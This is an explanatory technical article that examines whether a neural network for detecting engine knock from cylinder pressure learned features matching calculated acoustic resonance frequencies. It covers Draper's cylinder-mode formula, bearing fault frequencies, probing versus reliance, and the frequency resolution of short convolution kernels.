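# Checking Whether a Neural Network's Learned Features Match Known Physical Quantities

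## The question, and a network that detects engine knock

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights on labelled examples until the network's outputs fit the labels. Engineers train these networks on sensor signals such as cylinder pressure, bearing vibration and brain activity. The trained network often classifies new signals well, but it is hard to tell from several hundred thousand weights which patterns in the signal, called features, the classification depends on. For some machines, physicists can calculate in advance which frequencies ought to matter, and researchers can compare the network's features with those frequencies. A good match suggests that the network has learned the physics, but doesn't prove it.

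Ofner, Kefalas and colleagues (2022), in *Knock Detection in Combustion Engine Time Series*, drew that conclusion about a network that detects knock, a combustion fault of spark-ignition engines, from the pressure inside the cylinder. They report that it "learned physically meaningful features connected to engine-characteristic resonance frequencies". A body of gas or a structure oscillates in patterns called resonance modes, each with its own frequency, which depends on the size of the body and the speed of sound in it. They also take the result as support for theory-guided data science, the practice of building known physics into the design of a learning system. How useful the claim is to someone who runs engines depends on what "physically meaningful" means. The phrase fits at least three different findings about a network, and there can be good evidence for one of them and none for another.

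### Knock and the pressure trace

In a spark-ignition engine, the spark plug lights the mixture of fuel and air, and a flame front spreads across the chamber. Corrigan and Fontanesi (2021), in *Knock*, a review of a century of research, explain that knock begins when a pocket of unburnt gas ahead of the flame ignites by itself. That gas typically reacts much faster than the flame advances, and the reaction often sends a pressure wave across the chamber. In moderate knock, the wave travels at the speed of sound and reflects off the walls, creating standing waves at the chamber's resonance frequencies, roughly as in an organ pipe. These vibrations shake the engine structure and produce the metallic sound that gave knock its name.

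Severe knock can wreck an engine. The need to avoid knock also limits the compression ratio and therefore the efficiency, as the engineer Harry Ricardo described in 1922. Operators want to run engines close to the onset of knock without crossing it, so they need a detector that can check each combustion cycle for knock.

Normal combustion appears in a pressure trace as a smooth hump, and knock adds a fast ripple to it. The optical pressure indicators of the 1920s could not follow this ripple because their natural frequencies were between 1,200 and 1,700 Hz (hertz, oscillations per second), which Corrigan and Fontanesi judge too low. Modern sensors inside the cylinder can follow it. Ofner and colleagues preferred them to vibration sensors on the engine block, whose readings were noisy and depended strongly on where the sensor was placed.

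### From pressure to numbers

A digital recording is a list of measurements taken at regular intervals, and its sampling rate is the number of measurements per second. The engines in the knock study ran at 1,500 revolutions per minute, so the crankshaft turned 9,000 degrees every second. The recordings contain one pressure value per 0.1 degree, which gives a sampling rate of 90,000 values per second, or 90 kHz. At that rate, one full oscillation at 3,000 Hz spans 30 samples. A recording can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, which here is 45 kHz. The resonances that the group calculated for its engines lie between about 3 and 11 kHz, well below that limit.

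The group kept a 60-degree window from each cycle, starting when the piston is at the top of its stroke. The window holds 600 samples and lasts about 6.7 milliseconds, long enough for 20 oscillations at 3,000 Hz. They used the raw pressure values within this window, without filtering or rescaling.

The spectrum of such a window gives the strength of each frequency in it. For $N$ samples $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$ the discrete Fourier transform computes

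$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \, e^{-2\pi i k n / N},$$

and the size of $X_k$ measures the strength at the frequency $k$ times the sampling rate divided by $N$. With 600 samples at 90 kHz the entries sit 150 Hz apart. A pure 3,000 Hz ripple with an amplitude of 1 bar gives $|X_{20}| = 300$, since 20 × 150 = 3,000, and zero at every other entry up to 45 kHz. A real knocking cycle gives a messier picture, with a large contribution at the lowest frequencies from the hump and smaller peaks higher up from the ringing.

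A frequency band is a range of neighbouring frequencies. For example, the band from 3.6 to 4.2 kHz covers five entries of the 600-sample spectrum, $k = 24$ to $k = 28$. The usual test-bench criterion for knock starts with a band-pass filter, which keeps one band of the pressure signal and suppresses the rest. Engineers take the largest absolute value of the filtered pressure, called the maximum amplitude of pressure oscillation (MAPO), and compare it with a threshold. If the filtered pressure ranges from −1.2 to +0.9 bar, MAPO is 1.2 bar, and with a threshold of 1 bar the cycle counts as knocking. The method is simple, but its weakness is that engineers have to calibrate the threshold to the engine and often to the operating conditions.

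### The cycles and their labels

The data come from three large single-cylinder test engines of a type that drives electricity generators. Engines A and B are similar, both with a bore (cylinder diameter) of 145 mm, but B has a pre-chamber, a small separate volume for ignition. Engine C is bigger, with a bore of 190 mm. The data cover 2,880 cycles at 38 operating points, with 840 cycles from A, 1,500 from B and 540 from C.

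Five experienced engineers independently judged every cycle as "knock" or "normal", and a cycle counted as knocking if at least three voted for knock. All five agreed on 1,926 cycles, about 67%, so the labels for the other third reflect split votes. The majority labelled 1,585 cycles (55%) as knocking. The share was 36% for engine A, 72% for B and 37% for C.

### The network

The network belongs to the convolutional kind. A convolutional layer slides a short list of weights, the kernel or filter, along the signal and computes a weighted sum at every position:

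$$y_n = \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} w_j \, x_{n+j},$$

where $m$ is the kernel's length. Take the three weights (−1, 2, −1). On the steadily rising pressures 50, 51, 52 they give −50 + 102 − 52 = 0. On the small bump 50, 52, 50 they give 4. This kernel ignores constant pressure and constant slopes and responds to quick wiggles, so it acts as a crude filter for high frequencies. The designer chooses the length of a kernel; training finds the weights.

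Ofner and colleagues built four versions, Models a to d, with first-layer kernels of 30, 23, 18 and 11 samples, each matching one oscillation period at a frequency of interest. The models otherwise share one design, with three convolutional layers of 4, 8 and 16 channels. Kernels in the second layer are as long as those in the first, and kernels in the third are twice as long. After each of these layers, the network sets negative values to zero, and a pooling step then keeps the larger of every two neighbouring values, which halves the length of the signal. In Model d, these steps turn the 600 pressure values into 16 sequences of 69 values, or 1,104 numbers. Two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, reduce these to 552 numbers and then to one, which a final function maps to the range from 0 to 1. The training target was the fraction of experts who had voted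 for knock.

The group's evidence for physically meaningful features comes from the spectra of first-layer weights. In model d, the first convolutional layer has 44 weights (4 kernels of 11), while the first fully connected layer has about 610,000 parameters. Whatever the spectra look like, a great deal of computation happens between the first layer and the network's output.

### How well it classifies

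For the main experiment, the group trained on 70% of each engine's cycles, tested on the remaining 30%, and repeated this for ten splits. They ran three reference methods on the same windows. One was MAPO, with the threshold that best fitted each split. The other two used principal component analysis, which describes each pressure trace as a mixture of a few typical curves. One of these classified cycles by the mixture, and the other by the part of the trace that the mixture did not reproduce.

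| Method | First-layer kernel (samples) | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model a | 30 | 93.2% | 1.1 |
| Model b | 23 | 92.9% | 1.6 |
| Model c | 18 | 93.7% | 0.9 |
| Model d | 11 | 93.6% | 0.6 |
| MAPO | – | 86.4% | 0.8 |
| Principal components, residual | – | 84.7% | 1.1 |
| Principal components, mixture | – | 84.4% | 1.3 |

All the methods score above the 55% that always answering "knock" would achieve, so each detects knock to some extent. Ofner and colleagues treat Model d as the best version and write that it leads on the test sets in all but one category. In their table, however, Model c has a slightly higher mean, median and maximum, while Model d has a better worst split and more consistent results. A difference of 0.1 points is well within the scatter. The test figures are probably slightly too high for all four models, because the group used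 the test cycles to decide when to stop training, which they did when accuracy on the training and test cycles began to diverge.

The network also predicts how many experts voted for knock, a choice among six classes. The group reports in the abstract and conclusion that 78% of cycles received exactly the right class, but the table of means over the ten splits lists 70.3% for Model d and less for the others. The 70.3% figure is safer to use because it averages over all the runs. About 94% of cycles landed within one vote of the experts' count.

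The network's seven-point lead over MAPO is large, but an earlier study by the same group suggests that much of it comes from using one MAPO threshold for all three engines. In *Detection of Knocking Combustion Using the Continuous Wavelet Transformation*, Kefalas, Ofner and colleagues (2021) worked with what appear to be the same recordings, since the counts of cycles, operating points and knocking cycles all match. When they tuned the MAPO threshold to one engine at a time, it correctly classified between 92% and 94% of that engine's cycles, which comes close to the network's accuracy. They measured this on the same cycles they used for tuning, but adjusting a single number leaves little room for overfitting. The network's advantage is therefore mainly that it can handle all three engines without recalibration, which was one of the group's stated aims and makes it more interesting to know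 how the network does it.

High accuracy doesn't show that a network uses the ringing of the gas. A network that did would presumably score well, but so might one that used some other difference between knocking and normal cycles. Kefalas and colleagues reached 92.6% with a quite different network, which took a picture of frequency content over time as its input and had small square kernels that were not tuned to any resonance. In Models a to d, the choice of resonance that the kernels were tuned to also made little difference to accuracy.

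### Agreement, encoding and reliance

Agreement means that a frequency or other quantity read from the network matches the theoretical prediction within a stated tolerance. Suppose a first-layer kernel passes 4.0 kHz most strongly and the calculated resonance is 3.9 kHz. The two agree with a tolerance of 0.2 kHz but not with one of 0.05 kHz, so a claim of agreement without a tolerance has little content. The filter spectra in the knock study are evidence of this kind, but they only describe what the first layer lets through. Later layers may amplify it, combine it with something else or discard it.

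A network encodes a quantity if someone can read it from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes for a given input. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small separate classifier that they train on the activations while the network stays fixed. If a probe could recover the strength of the ringing from the third layer of the knock network, that layer would encode the strength, but the network's output might still not depend on it.

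Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, used language data to show that a network can encode information that doesn't help with its task. Their networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One training set contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Another set of equal size had mixed tenses. A probe recovered tense from new sentences with 82.8% accuracy for one type of network trained only on the past tense, and with 82.9% for the same type trained on mixed tenses, where guessing gives 50%. Much of this information came from ready-made word representations. When the researchers started from random ones, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63% for both versions, which was still above chance. In an artificial task, they inserted a letter at random into half of the strings.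 The letter was unrelated to the right answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer internal units encoded less of this useless information.

An engine network could likewise encode the bore or the peak pressure without using it. Ravichander and colleagues point out that a failed probe is more informative than a successful one. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) explains that a network can use only information that its activations contain, but a probe may find a different version of a quantity from the one the network uses.

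A network relies on a quantity if changing only that quantity would change its predictions on realistic data. Establishing reliance therefore requires an intervention. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that a probe's accuracy is no evidence for or against a network's use of a property, so they removed the property from the activations and measured the effect on the network's behaviour. The equivalent test for a pressure signal is to alter the ringing and leave the rest of the trace unchanged.

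Ofner's later wording shifts from a claim of connection to a claim of reliance. The 2022 paper describes features as "connected to" resonance frequencies, which a match between spectra could support. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Data-Driven Anomaly Detection and Virtual Sensing for Engine Control* (2024), Ofner writes that the networks "exploit frequency patterns of the concerned signals to detect excited resonances". Filter spectra alone do not establish that the networks rely on these patterns.

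The difference between agreement and encoding matters to an engineer who wants to move a network from a 145 mm engine to a 190 mm engine, where the lowest calculated resonance drops from 3.9 to 3.0 kHz. Agreement lets the engineer check whether the filters still pass the new frequency. If they block it, little of the ringing will reach the later layers, and the network will probably need retraining. If they pass it, the information is at least available to those layers. Encoding on cycles from the new engine would justify keeping the convolutional layers and training only a new final stage, which is less work than retraining the whole network. The engineer can't tell from either finding whether the network will work unchanged.

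Knowing exactly what the network relies on comes closest to predicting how it will perform on an engine with a different bore. A network that depends on strong oscillation near 3.9 kHz may miss knock at 3.0 kHz, while one that responds to ringing at whatever frequency the bore produces should still detect it. The two networks could behave identically on the 145 mm engines.

A network can do well on its original task and poorly on a related one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted trajectories accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. Its force predictions were poor, and the law that best described them made no physical sense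 and changed with the sample of solar systems. This test measures what a network carries over to a new task, so it does not establish which quantities the orbit predictions relied on. But the engineer with the new engine needs a network whose learning carries over. When Ofner and colleagues retrained Model d on the two 145 mm engines alone, it classified 75% of the 190 mm engine's cycles correctly. A network that relied on fixed frequencies or on the smaller engines' pressure levels would lose accuracy in this way.

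## Calculating the frequencies that theory predicts

The resonance frequencies in the knock study come from a formula in Draper (1938), *The Physical Processes Accompanying Detonation in the Internal Combustion Engine*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Draper treated the ringing after knock as sound in a closed cylinder of hot gas and calculated the frequencies at which the gas can resonate. The formula uses the cylinder's bore, the speed of sound and a list of constants. The bore is easy to measure and the constants are purely mathematical, so most of the uncertainty comes from the speed of sound and from chambers that are not quite cylindrical.

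### Sound waves in a cylinder

Suppose the chamber is a cylinder with flat ends and rigid walls, the gas has the same temperature everywhere, and the pressure swings are small compared with the average pressure. The excess pressure $p$ then obeys the wave equation

$$\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial r^2} + \frac{1}{r}\frac{\partial p}{\partial r} + \frac{1}{r^2}\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial \theta^2} + \frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial z^2} = \frac{1}{a^2}\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial t^2},$$

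where $r$ is the distance from the cylinder's axis, $\theta$ the angle around it, $z$ the height and $a$ the speed of sound. *Combustion Dynamics of Ten-injector Rocket Engine Using Flamelet Progress Variable* (2022) uses the same equation for a round rocket chamber and names one more simplification, which is that it neglects the average flow of the gas.

Draper looked for solutions that are a product of one function for each coordinate:

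$$p = J_m(kr)\,\cos(m\theta)\,\cos(q\pi z/h)\,\cos(2\pi f t).$$

Here $h$ is the height of the chamber. The number $m$ must be whole because the pressure has to return to the same value after a full turn around the axis, and $q$ must be whole because the gas cannot move through the piston or the cylinder head. The Bessel function $J_m$ is a wavy curve that describes how pressure varies along the radius of a round chamber, much as a cosine describes how it varies along a straight pipe. The value of $k$ sets how rapidly the curve oscillates along the radius.

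The side wall determines $k$. Gas accelerates only where the pressure changes from one place to the next, and at the wall it cannot move outwards, so the slope of the pressure along the radius must be zero there. With $D$ for the bore, this means $J_m'(kD/2) = 0$. Only certain values of $kD/2$ satisfy the condition, and these are the constants $B$. If the pressure does not vary with height ($q = 0$), the wave equation also requires $2\pi f = ak$, and putting $k = 2B/D$ into it gives

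$$f = \frac{aB}{\pi D}.$$

The smallest constant, 1.841, belongs to the first circumferential mode, in which the gas sloshes from one side of the cylinder to the other, and the pressure is highest on one side when it is lowest on the opposite side. The second and third circumferential modes divide the circle into four and six sectors of alternating pressure. In the first radial mode, the pressure rises at the centre while it falls at the rim. In a combined mode, the pressure varies both around the axis and along the radius.

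Ofner and colleagues estimate the speed of sound at 966 m/s for gas at a maximum temperature of 2,500 K. For a 145 mm bore, the lowest mode then has a frequency of 966 × 1.841 / (3.1416 × 0.145) ≈ 3,900 Hz. The table gives the frequencies of all five modes they consider, both at 2,500 K and after the gas has cooled to 2,000 K.

| Mode | $B$ | 145 mm, 2,500 K | 145 mm, 2,000 K | 190 mm, 2,500 K | 190 mm, 2,000 K |
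|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First circumferential | 1.841 | 3.9 kHz | 3.5 kHz | 3.0 kHz | 2.7 kHz |
| Second circumferential | 3.054 | 6.5 kHz | 5.8 kHz | 4.9 kHz | 4.4 kHz |
| First radial | 3.831 | 8.1 kHz | 7.3 kHz | 6.2 kHz | 5.5 kHz |
| Third circumferential | 4.201 | 8.9 kHz | 8.0 kHz | 6.8 kHz | 6.1 kHz |
| First combined | 5.318 | 11.3 kHz | 10.1 kHz | 8.6 kHz | 7.7 kHz |

The knock paper gives 8.5 and 6.5 kHz for the third circumferential mode, but the formula gives 8.9 and 6.8. Both of the paper's values would follow from a constant of about 4.01 instead of the formula's 4.201, so someone probably mistyped a digit. The paper's value for a 65 mm engine, 19.9 kHz, does follow from 4.201. The error can change whether a frequency counts as a match, because the group aimed Model d's kernels at 7.8 to 8.7 kHz, a range that includes 8.5 but not 8.9.

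The last constant is slightly off too. The value 5.318 belongs to the fourth circumferential mode, and Draper gives 5.332 for the combined one. The mix-up makes no practical difference, because the two frequencies are only 30 Hz apart at 145 mm. But the higher modes can be so close in frequency that a filter passing that frequency can't be assigned to just one of them. In Draper's table for a small test engine, for example, three quite different modes lie between 18,800 and 18,950 Hz.

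The short formula also leaves out every mode in which the pressure varies with height. With those included it becomes

$$f = \frac{a}{2}\sqrt{\left(\frac{2B}{\pi D}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{q}{h}\right)^2}.$$

In Draper's engine the chamber was only about 30 mm high with the piston at the top, and the first purely vertical mode was at 15.4 kHz, far above the lowest sideways mode. The frequency of this mode can be much lower in a large engine. In a chamber 80 mm high, it would be 6.0 kHz when the speed of sound is 966 m/s, close to the 6.2 kHz of the first radial mode in the 190 mm engine. The frequency falls further as the piston moves down and the chamber gets taller. Ofner and colleagues had to keep all the engine dimensions except the bore confidential, so readers of their paper cannot calculate the vertical modes.

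### How well the formula predicts real knock

The speed of sound in a gas is proportional to the square root of its absolute temperature. If the gas cools from 2,500 to 2,000 K, the frequency of every mode falls by about 11%, to $\sqrt{0.8}$ of its earlier value. This can happen within one cycle, because the gas cools as it expands and pushes the piston down. The lowest mode of a 145 mm engine then falls by about 410 Hz, which is nearly three entries of the 600-sample spectrum. After this cooling, the third circumferential mode is at 8.0 kHz, below the 8.1 kHz where the first radial mode started, so a peak at 8.0 kHz could come from either mode.

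Bares (2018) credits Draper with the first description of this drift. Bares developed a new transform to characterize the resonance and used the results to improve an estimate of how much gas the cylinder holds. Because of the drift, theory predicts a range of frequencies for each mode, and a neural network's features can be checked against that range.

The starting temperature is also uncertain. The knock study uses a maximum temperature of 2,500 K for all 38 operating points, although some ran with up to 1.9 times as much air as the fuel needed. Such lean mixtures burn cooler, so 2,500 K is probably too high for many cycles. The temperature also varies within the chamber. Draper put these differences at about 10%, which changes the speed of sound by less than 5%.

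Draper tested the formula on a CFR engine, a standard engine for rating fuels, with a flat piston, a flat cylinder head and a bore of 82.6 mm. He calculated the speed of sound at each crank angle from the pressure and density of the gas. He then compared the predicted frequency of the lowest mode with the frequency he measured during a severely knocking cycle. The largest gap was 5%, at the first point he could measure. From 40 to 100 degrees after the top of the stroke, the predicted and measured frequencies agreed so closely that he called it an almost perfect check.

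For 20 degrees, Draper gives a gas temperature of 3,900 °F (about 2,420 K) and a ratio of specific heats of 1.24. If the gas has the molecular weight of air, a rough calculation gives a speed of sound of about 930 m/s and a lowest mode of 6.6 kHz. He measured 6.9 kHz, about 5% more. Draper suggested that the early gap may have arisen because the pressure swings were too large for the theory of sound to apply, or because he misread the frequency from a distorted wave. At 20 degrees the swings were about 2 bar, a tenth of the average pressure.

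This is good evidence for the lowest mode in a simple chamber, but much weaker evidence for the rest of the table, because Draper analysed a single record and picked it partly for its simple wave. Many of his other records were too complicated for exact analysis. An earlier investigation he began in 1931 also found close agreement, in two engines with flat heads and pistons. But the engines in the knock study have three different cylinder heads, and two of them have pre-chambers.

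Mittal (2018), in *Distribution of Knock Frequencies in Modern Engines Compared to Historical Data*, notes that most knock studies still rely on Draper's analysis, although resonance frequencies depend strongly on the chamber's geometry and the conditions inside it. Because engines and fuels now operate under very different conditions from those of the 1930s, he expected the frequencies to have shifted. For a reliable reference for a particular engine, it is therefore safer to measure its knock spectrum as well as calculate it.

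Such a measurement depends on where the sensor is. In the first circumferential mode, the pressure does not change along one plane through the cylinder's axis. A sensor on that plane does not detect the mode, while one a quarter-turn away records it at full strength. Draper saw this in a severely knocking cycle, when one of his two sensors recorded a strong, simple wave and the other a weak, complicated one. The roles reversed in a later cycle, which he attributed to the knock starting in a different place. He also found that light knock excited mainly high frequencies and that the lowest mode grew stronger as knock became more severe. Shahlari (2016), in *An Investigation of the Knock Measurement*, recorded the pressure with three sensors at once and simulated the wave equation for the actual chamber to study how sensor location biases the result. A network trained on one sensor can only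 learn the modes that sensor detects, so a missing match with some mode in the table may be due more to the sensor's location than to the network.

Ordinary knock detection can tolerate most of this uncertainty. *Knock Intensity Distribution and a Stochastic Control Framework for Knock Control* (2019) filters the pressure from 3 to 25 kHz, a band chosen from the engine's dimensions and the speed of sound. This band is wide enough to capture the ringing whatever the modes' exact frequencies. But it is too wide to be a useful standard for a network's filters, since almost any filter that responds to fast ripples would pass.

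### When the predicted frequency is missing from the raw spectrum

In the knock example, the gas vibrates at the predicted frequency, so the raw pressure spectrum should have a peak there. Rolling bearings work differently. A bearing lets a shaft turn on balls that roll between an inner and an outer ring. If one of the rings has a crack, each passing ball strikes it, and the rate of these strikes is the characteristic fault frequency. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, give the standard formulas:

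$$f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{n}{2} f_r \left(1 - \frac{d}{D_b}\cos\alpha\right), \qquad f_{\text{inner}} = \frac{n}{2} f_r \left(1 + \frac{d}{D_b}\cos\alpha\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of balls, $f_r$ the number of shaft turns per second, $d$ the diameter of a ball, $D_b$ the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres, and $\alpha$ the contact angle, which is zero when the balls press straight outwards.

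The formulas follow from rolling without slipping. The outer ring stands still and the inner ring turns, so the centre of each ball moves at half the speed of the inner ring's surface. The balls therefore circle the shaft slightly less than $f_r/2$ times per second, and $n$ balls pass a crack in the outer ring on every lap. A crack in the inner ring moves in the same direction as the balls but faster, and overtakes them at the frequency given by the second formula. The two frequencies add up to $n f_r$.

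For example, a bearing might have 8 balls, a diameter ratio of 0.24 and a contact angle of zero. At 1,500 revolutions per minute, the shaft turns 25 times per second, so the outer-ring frequency is 4 × 25 × 0.76 = 76 Hz and the inner-ring frequency is 124 Hz. At 900 revolutions per minute, these frequencies fall to about 46 and 74 Hz.

The raw vibration has little energy at 76 Hz because each strike makes the surrounding machine parts ring at their own resonance, often several thousand hertz. The ringing dies away before the next ball arrives. Decker and colleagues model the signal as a regular train of impulses, each of which starts a decaying oscillation. The spectrum of the impulses alone has equally strong lines at 76 Hz and all its multiples. The machine parts then amplify the lines near their resonance and suppress the others. For a resonance at 4 kHz with a decay time of 1 millisecond,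 the line at 76 Hz is about 280 times weaker than the strongest lines near 4 kHz. When the shaft slows to 900 revolutions per minute, the energy stays near 4 kHz because the machine parts have not changed, but the spacing of the lines shrinks from 76 to 46 Hz.

Engineers recover the strike rate from the signal's envelope, the slowly varying outline of its amplitude. They first compute the Hilbert transform $\mathcal{H}(x)$, which shifts every frequency component of the signal $x$ by a quarter of its period and so turns a cosine into a sine. The envelope is

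$$A(t) = \sqrt{x(t)^2 + \mathcal{H}(x)(t)^2}.$$

For a steady tone, $\cos^2 + \sin^2 = 1$, so the envelope is flat. If the tone gets louder and quieter 76 times per second, the envelope rises and falls at the same rate. The spectrum of $A$, called the envelope spectrum, then has peaks at 76 Hz and its multiples (152 Hz, 228 Hz and so on).

Measured peaks rarely fall exactly at the calculated frequencies, because real balls slip a little. In *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (2023), Decker, Lebacher and Tresp allow a deviation of 2% around the outer-ring frequency and its harmonics. Their signals contain 16,000 samples at 64 kHz, a quarter of a second, so the entries of the spectrum are 4 Hz apart. At 76 Hz, 2% is only 1.5 Hz, less than the gap between two entries, so the length of the recording limits the comparison more than the slip does. At the tenth harmonic, 760 Hz, the allowance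 is 15 Hz on either side, which covers several entries.

Even a correct calculation doesn't guarantee a visible peak. Decker and colleagues built a simple detector that reports an outer-ring fault when the fault frequency and its harmonics hold a large enough share of the envelope spectrum's energy. It found 75% of the fault signals from bearings worn out in accelerated life tests, and 70% of its alarms were correct, even though the group had picked the best threshold for that dataset. A network that detects the remaining quarter, which fell below the threshold, must be using something else, so a mismatch with the textbook frequency would not count against it.

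### Choices to make before looking at the network

A researcher who looks at the network first can nearly always find a prediction that fits, because there are so many modes, temperatures and ways to draw a spectrum. It is safer to write the prediction down beforehand, starting with which modes count. For the knock network, the lowest circumferential mode is the natural choice because it is well separated from the others and Draper's measurements support it best. If all five modes count for both bores, and each mode's frequency may drift as the gas cools from 2,500 to 2,000 K, the predictions cover about 60% of the range from 2.7 to 11.3 kHz, so a peak placed at random in that range would match more often than not.

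The tolerance for a match should reflect the uncertainty in the predicted frequency. For the lowest mode at 145 mm, cooling gives a range of 3.5 to 3.9 kHz, and Draper's 5% error widens it to roughly 3.3 to 4.1 kHz. A bearing's geometry and shaft speed are known much more precisely than the temperature of burning gas, so a 2% tolerance is reasonable for bearings but far too strict for knock. Ofner and colleagues calculated their modes before training because they needed them to choose the kernel lengths, but they did not state how close a filter's peak had to be to a calculated frequency to count as a match.

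The researcher also has to choose the domain, or form of the signal, in which to make the comparison. The raw spectrum suits knock, but it would make a good network look wrong for a bearing. One period of the 76 Hz strike rate spans 842 samples at a 64 kHz sampling rate, more than a short first-layer kernel can hold, so the kernels might respond only to the 4 kHz ringing. Later layers could still recover the strike rate, because setting negative values to zero and then pooling roughly computes an envelope. Decker and colleagues therefore score the importance of each frequency in the envelope spectrum, although their networks take the raw vibration as input.

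## Reading the frequency response of learned filters

Ofner and colleagues looked for the predicted frequencies in the weights of the network's first layer. This layer is a natural place to start because it is the only one that works directly on the pressure signal, and a short calculation turns its weights into a frequency response. But a kernel of 11 weights has very coarse frequency resolution, so it shows the resonances poorly, and even a finer resolution may not reveal what the network uses a filter for.

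### From weights to a frequency response

Engineers call a sliding weighted sum a finite impulse response (FIR) filter. If the input is an impulse, meaning a single 1 with zeros everywhere else, the output is the list of weights in reverse order, followed by zeros. The response is called finite because it ends after $m$ samples.

If the input is a pure tone, the output is a tone of the same frequency, and only its size and timing change. To see this, put $x_n = e^{2\pi i f n / f_s}$ into the formula for a convolutional layer, where $f_s$ is the sampling rate:

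$$y_n = \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} w_j \, e^{2\pi i f (n+j)/f_s} = H(f)\, x_n, \qquad H(f) = \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} w_j \, e^{2\pi i f j / f_s}.$$

$H(f)$ is the frequency response, and its size $|H(f)|$ is the factor by which the filter strengthens or weakens a tone at frequency $f$. The sum has the same form as the discrete Fourier transform except for the sign in the exponent, which doesn't affect the size when the weights are real. A researcher can therefore run an FFT on the weights and plot the sizes to see which frequencies the filter passes.

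The kernel (−1, 2, −1) has the magnitude response $|H(f)| = 2 - 2\cos(2\pi f/f_s)$. At a sampling rate of 90 kHz, this is 0 for constant pressure, 0.07 at 3.9 kHz, the lowest mode of a 145 mm engine, and 4 at 45 kHz. The filter therefore reduces a 1 bar ripple at that lowest mode to an amplitude of 0.07 bar.

The input to the next layer also depends on how strong each frequency is in the signal. Suppose a kernel's response is 1 at a resonance and 0.1 at zero frequency, and the trace is a 1 bar ripple at the resonance on top of a slowly varying pressure of 50 bar. The ripple contributes 1 bar to the output and the slow pressure contributes 5 bar, even though a plot of the response would show a clear peak at the resonance. The response at zero frequency is the sum of the kernel's weights, so it is easy to report beside the peaks.

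### The knock kernels and their spectra

Each kernel spans one period of its target frequency, so its length is the sampling rate divided by that frequency, rounded to a whole number. Models a, b and c are tuned to modes of the engines in the data: the lowest mode for a 190 mm bore (3.0 kHz), the lowest for a 145 mm bore (3.9 kHz) and the second circumferential mode for a 190 mm bore (4.9 kHz). The group chose Model d's range, 7.8 to 8.7 kHz, for the lower modes of small engines, such as 8.7 kHz for a 65 mm bore. The data contain no engine of that size, but the range also includes some higher modes of the larger engines.

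Ofner and colleagues expected the first layer to amplify one frequency, which would appear as a single dominant peak. They ran an FFT on the first-layer weights from the best-performing instances of Models a and d, found distinct peaks, and concluded that the layer learns a sinusoidal pattern with one dominant component. They also observed that both models have higher amplitudes in the same regions, and that Model d's spectrum is essentially a lower-resolution version of Model a's. Their discussion doesn't give the frequencies of the peaks or measure how far they are from the calculated modes, so the connection to the resonances is based only on how the plotted curves look.

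The shared regions don't fit the design rule well. Models a and d have target frequencies of 3.0 and 8.2 kHz, so their spectra should peak in different places if kernel length tuned the layer to its target. It seems more likely that the training data determine where the amplitudes are high and the kernel length determines how sharply they stand out. That would support the claim that the layer learned something from the signals. But the pressure traces share other features besides ringing, and the filters may have adapted to the hump or to the steepness of the pressure rise.

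The group also uses the spectra to explain accuracy, arguing that Model d's wide peak suits a mix of engines with different resonances, while longer kernels can overfit to the exact frequencies in the training cycles. Their accuracy figures offer little support for this explanation. Averaged over the ten splits, Model a does 1.4 points better on training cycles than on test cycles, and Model d does 1.6 points better. If Model a were overfitting more, its gap should be larger than Model d's.

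### How much one period can resolve

Two tones look alike over a short stretch of signal. To tell them apart reliably, a filter has to cover enough time for one to gain about a full cycle on the other. The smallest frequency gap a kernel can resolve is therefore roughly the sampling rate divided by the kernel's length in samples, which is also the spacing between the entries of its spectrum. Tones at 3.9 and 6.5 kHz require 0.38 milliseconds, or 35 samples at 90 kHz, but an 11-sample kernel covers only 0.12 milliseconds.

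| Model | Kernel length | Frequency resolution | Spectrum entries between 2.7 and 11.3 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 30 samples | 3.0 kHz | 3.0, 6.0 and 9.0 kHz |
| b | 23 samples | 3.9 kHz | 3.9 and 7.8 kHz |
| c | 18 samples | 5.0 kHz | 5.0 and 10.0 kHz |
| d | 11 samples | 8.2 kHz | 8.2 kHz |

In a 145 mm engine, all five calculated modes lie between 3.9 and 11.3 kHz. This 7.4 kHz span is less than one resolution step of Model d, so its kernels can't tell the modes apart. Model a has a finer step of 3.0 kHz, but this is still more than the widest gap between neighbouring modes, 2.6 kHz. A kernel would need more than 100 samples to separate the modes at 8.1 and 8.9 kHz.

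A short kernel can cancel one exact frequency and keep a nearby one, but it passes the nearby one much more weakly than distant frequencies. The kernel (1, −1.80, 1) removes 6.5 kHz almost completely. It multiplies the amplitude at 3.9 kHz by 0.13 and the amplitude at 45 kHz by 3.8, so its spectrum has no peak at 3.9 kHz.

The design also partly determines the peak's position. Each kernel is as long as one period of its target frequency, so the first nonzero frequency in its FFT is the target frequency, whatever the weights are. For model d's 11-weight kernels, the FFT has only one frequency in the range of the resonances, 8.2 kHz, so any peak in that range appears there.

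A kernel whose 11 weights rise in a straight line from −5 to 5 measures how steeply the pressure is climbing, which has nothing to do with ringing. Its spectrum is zero at zero frequency, peaks at 8.2 kHz with a value of 19.5, and falls off from there. Yet that peak is within 0.1 kHz of the frequency in the table of modes for the first radial mode at 145 mm.

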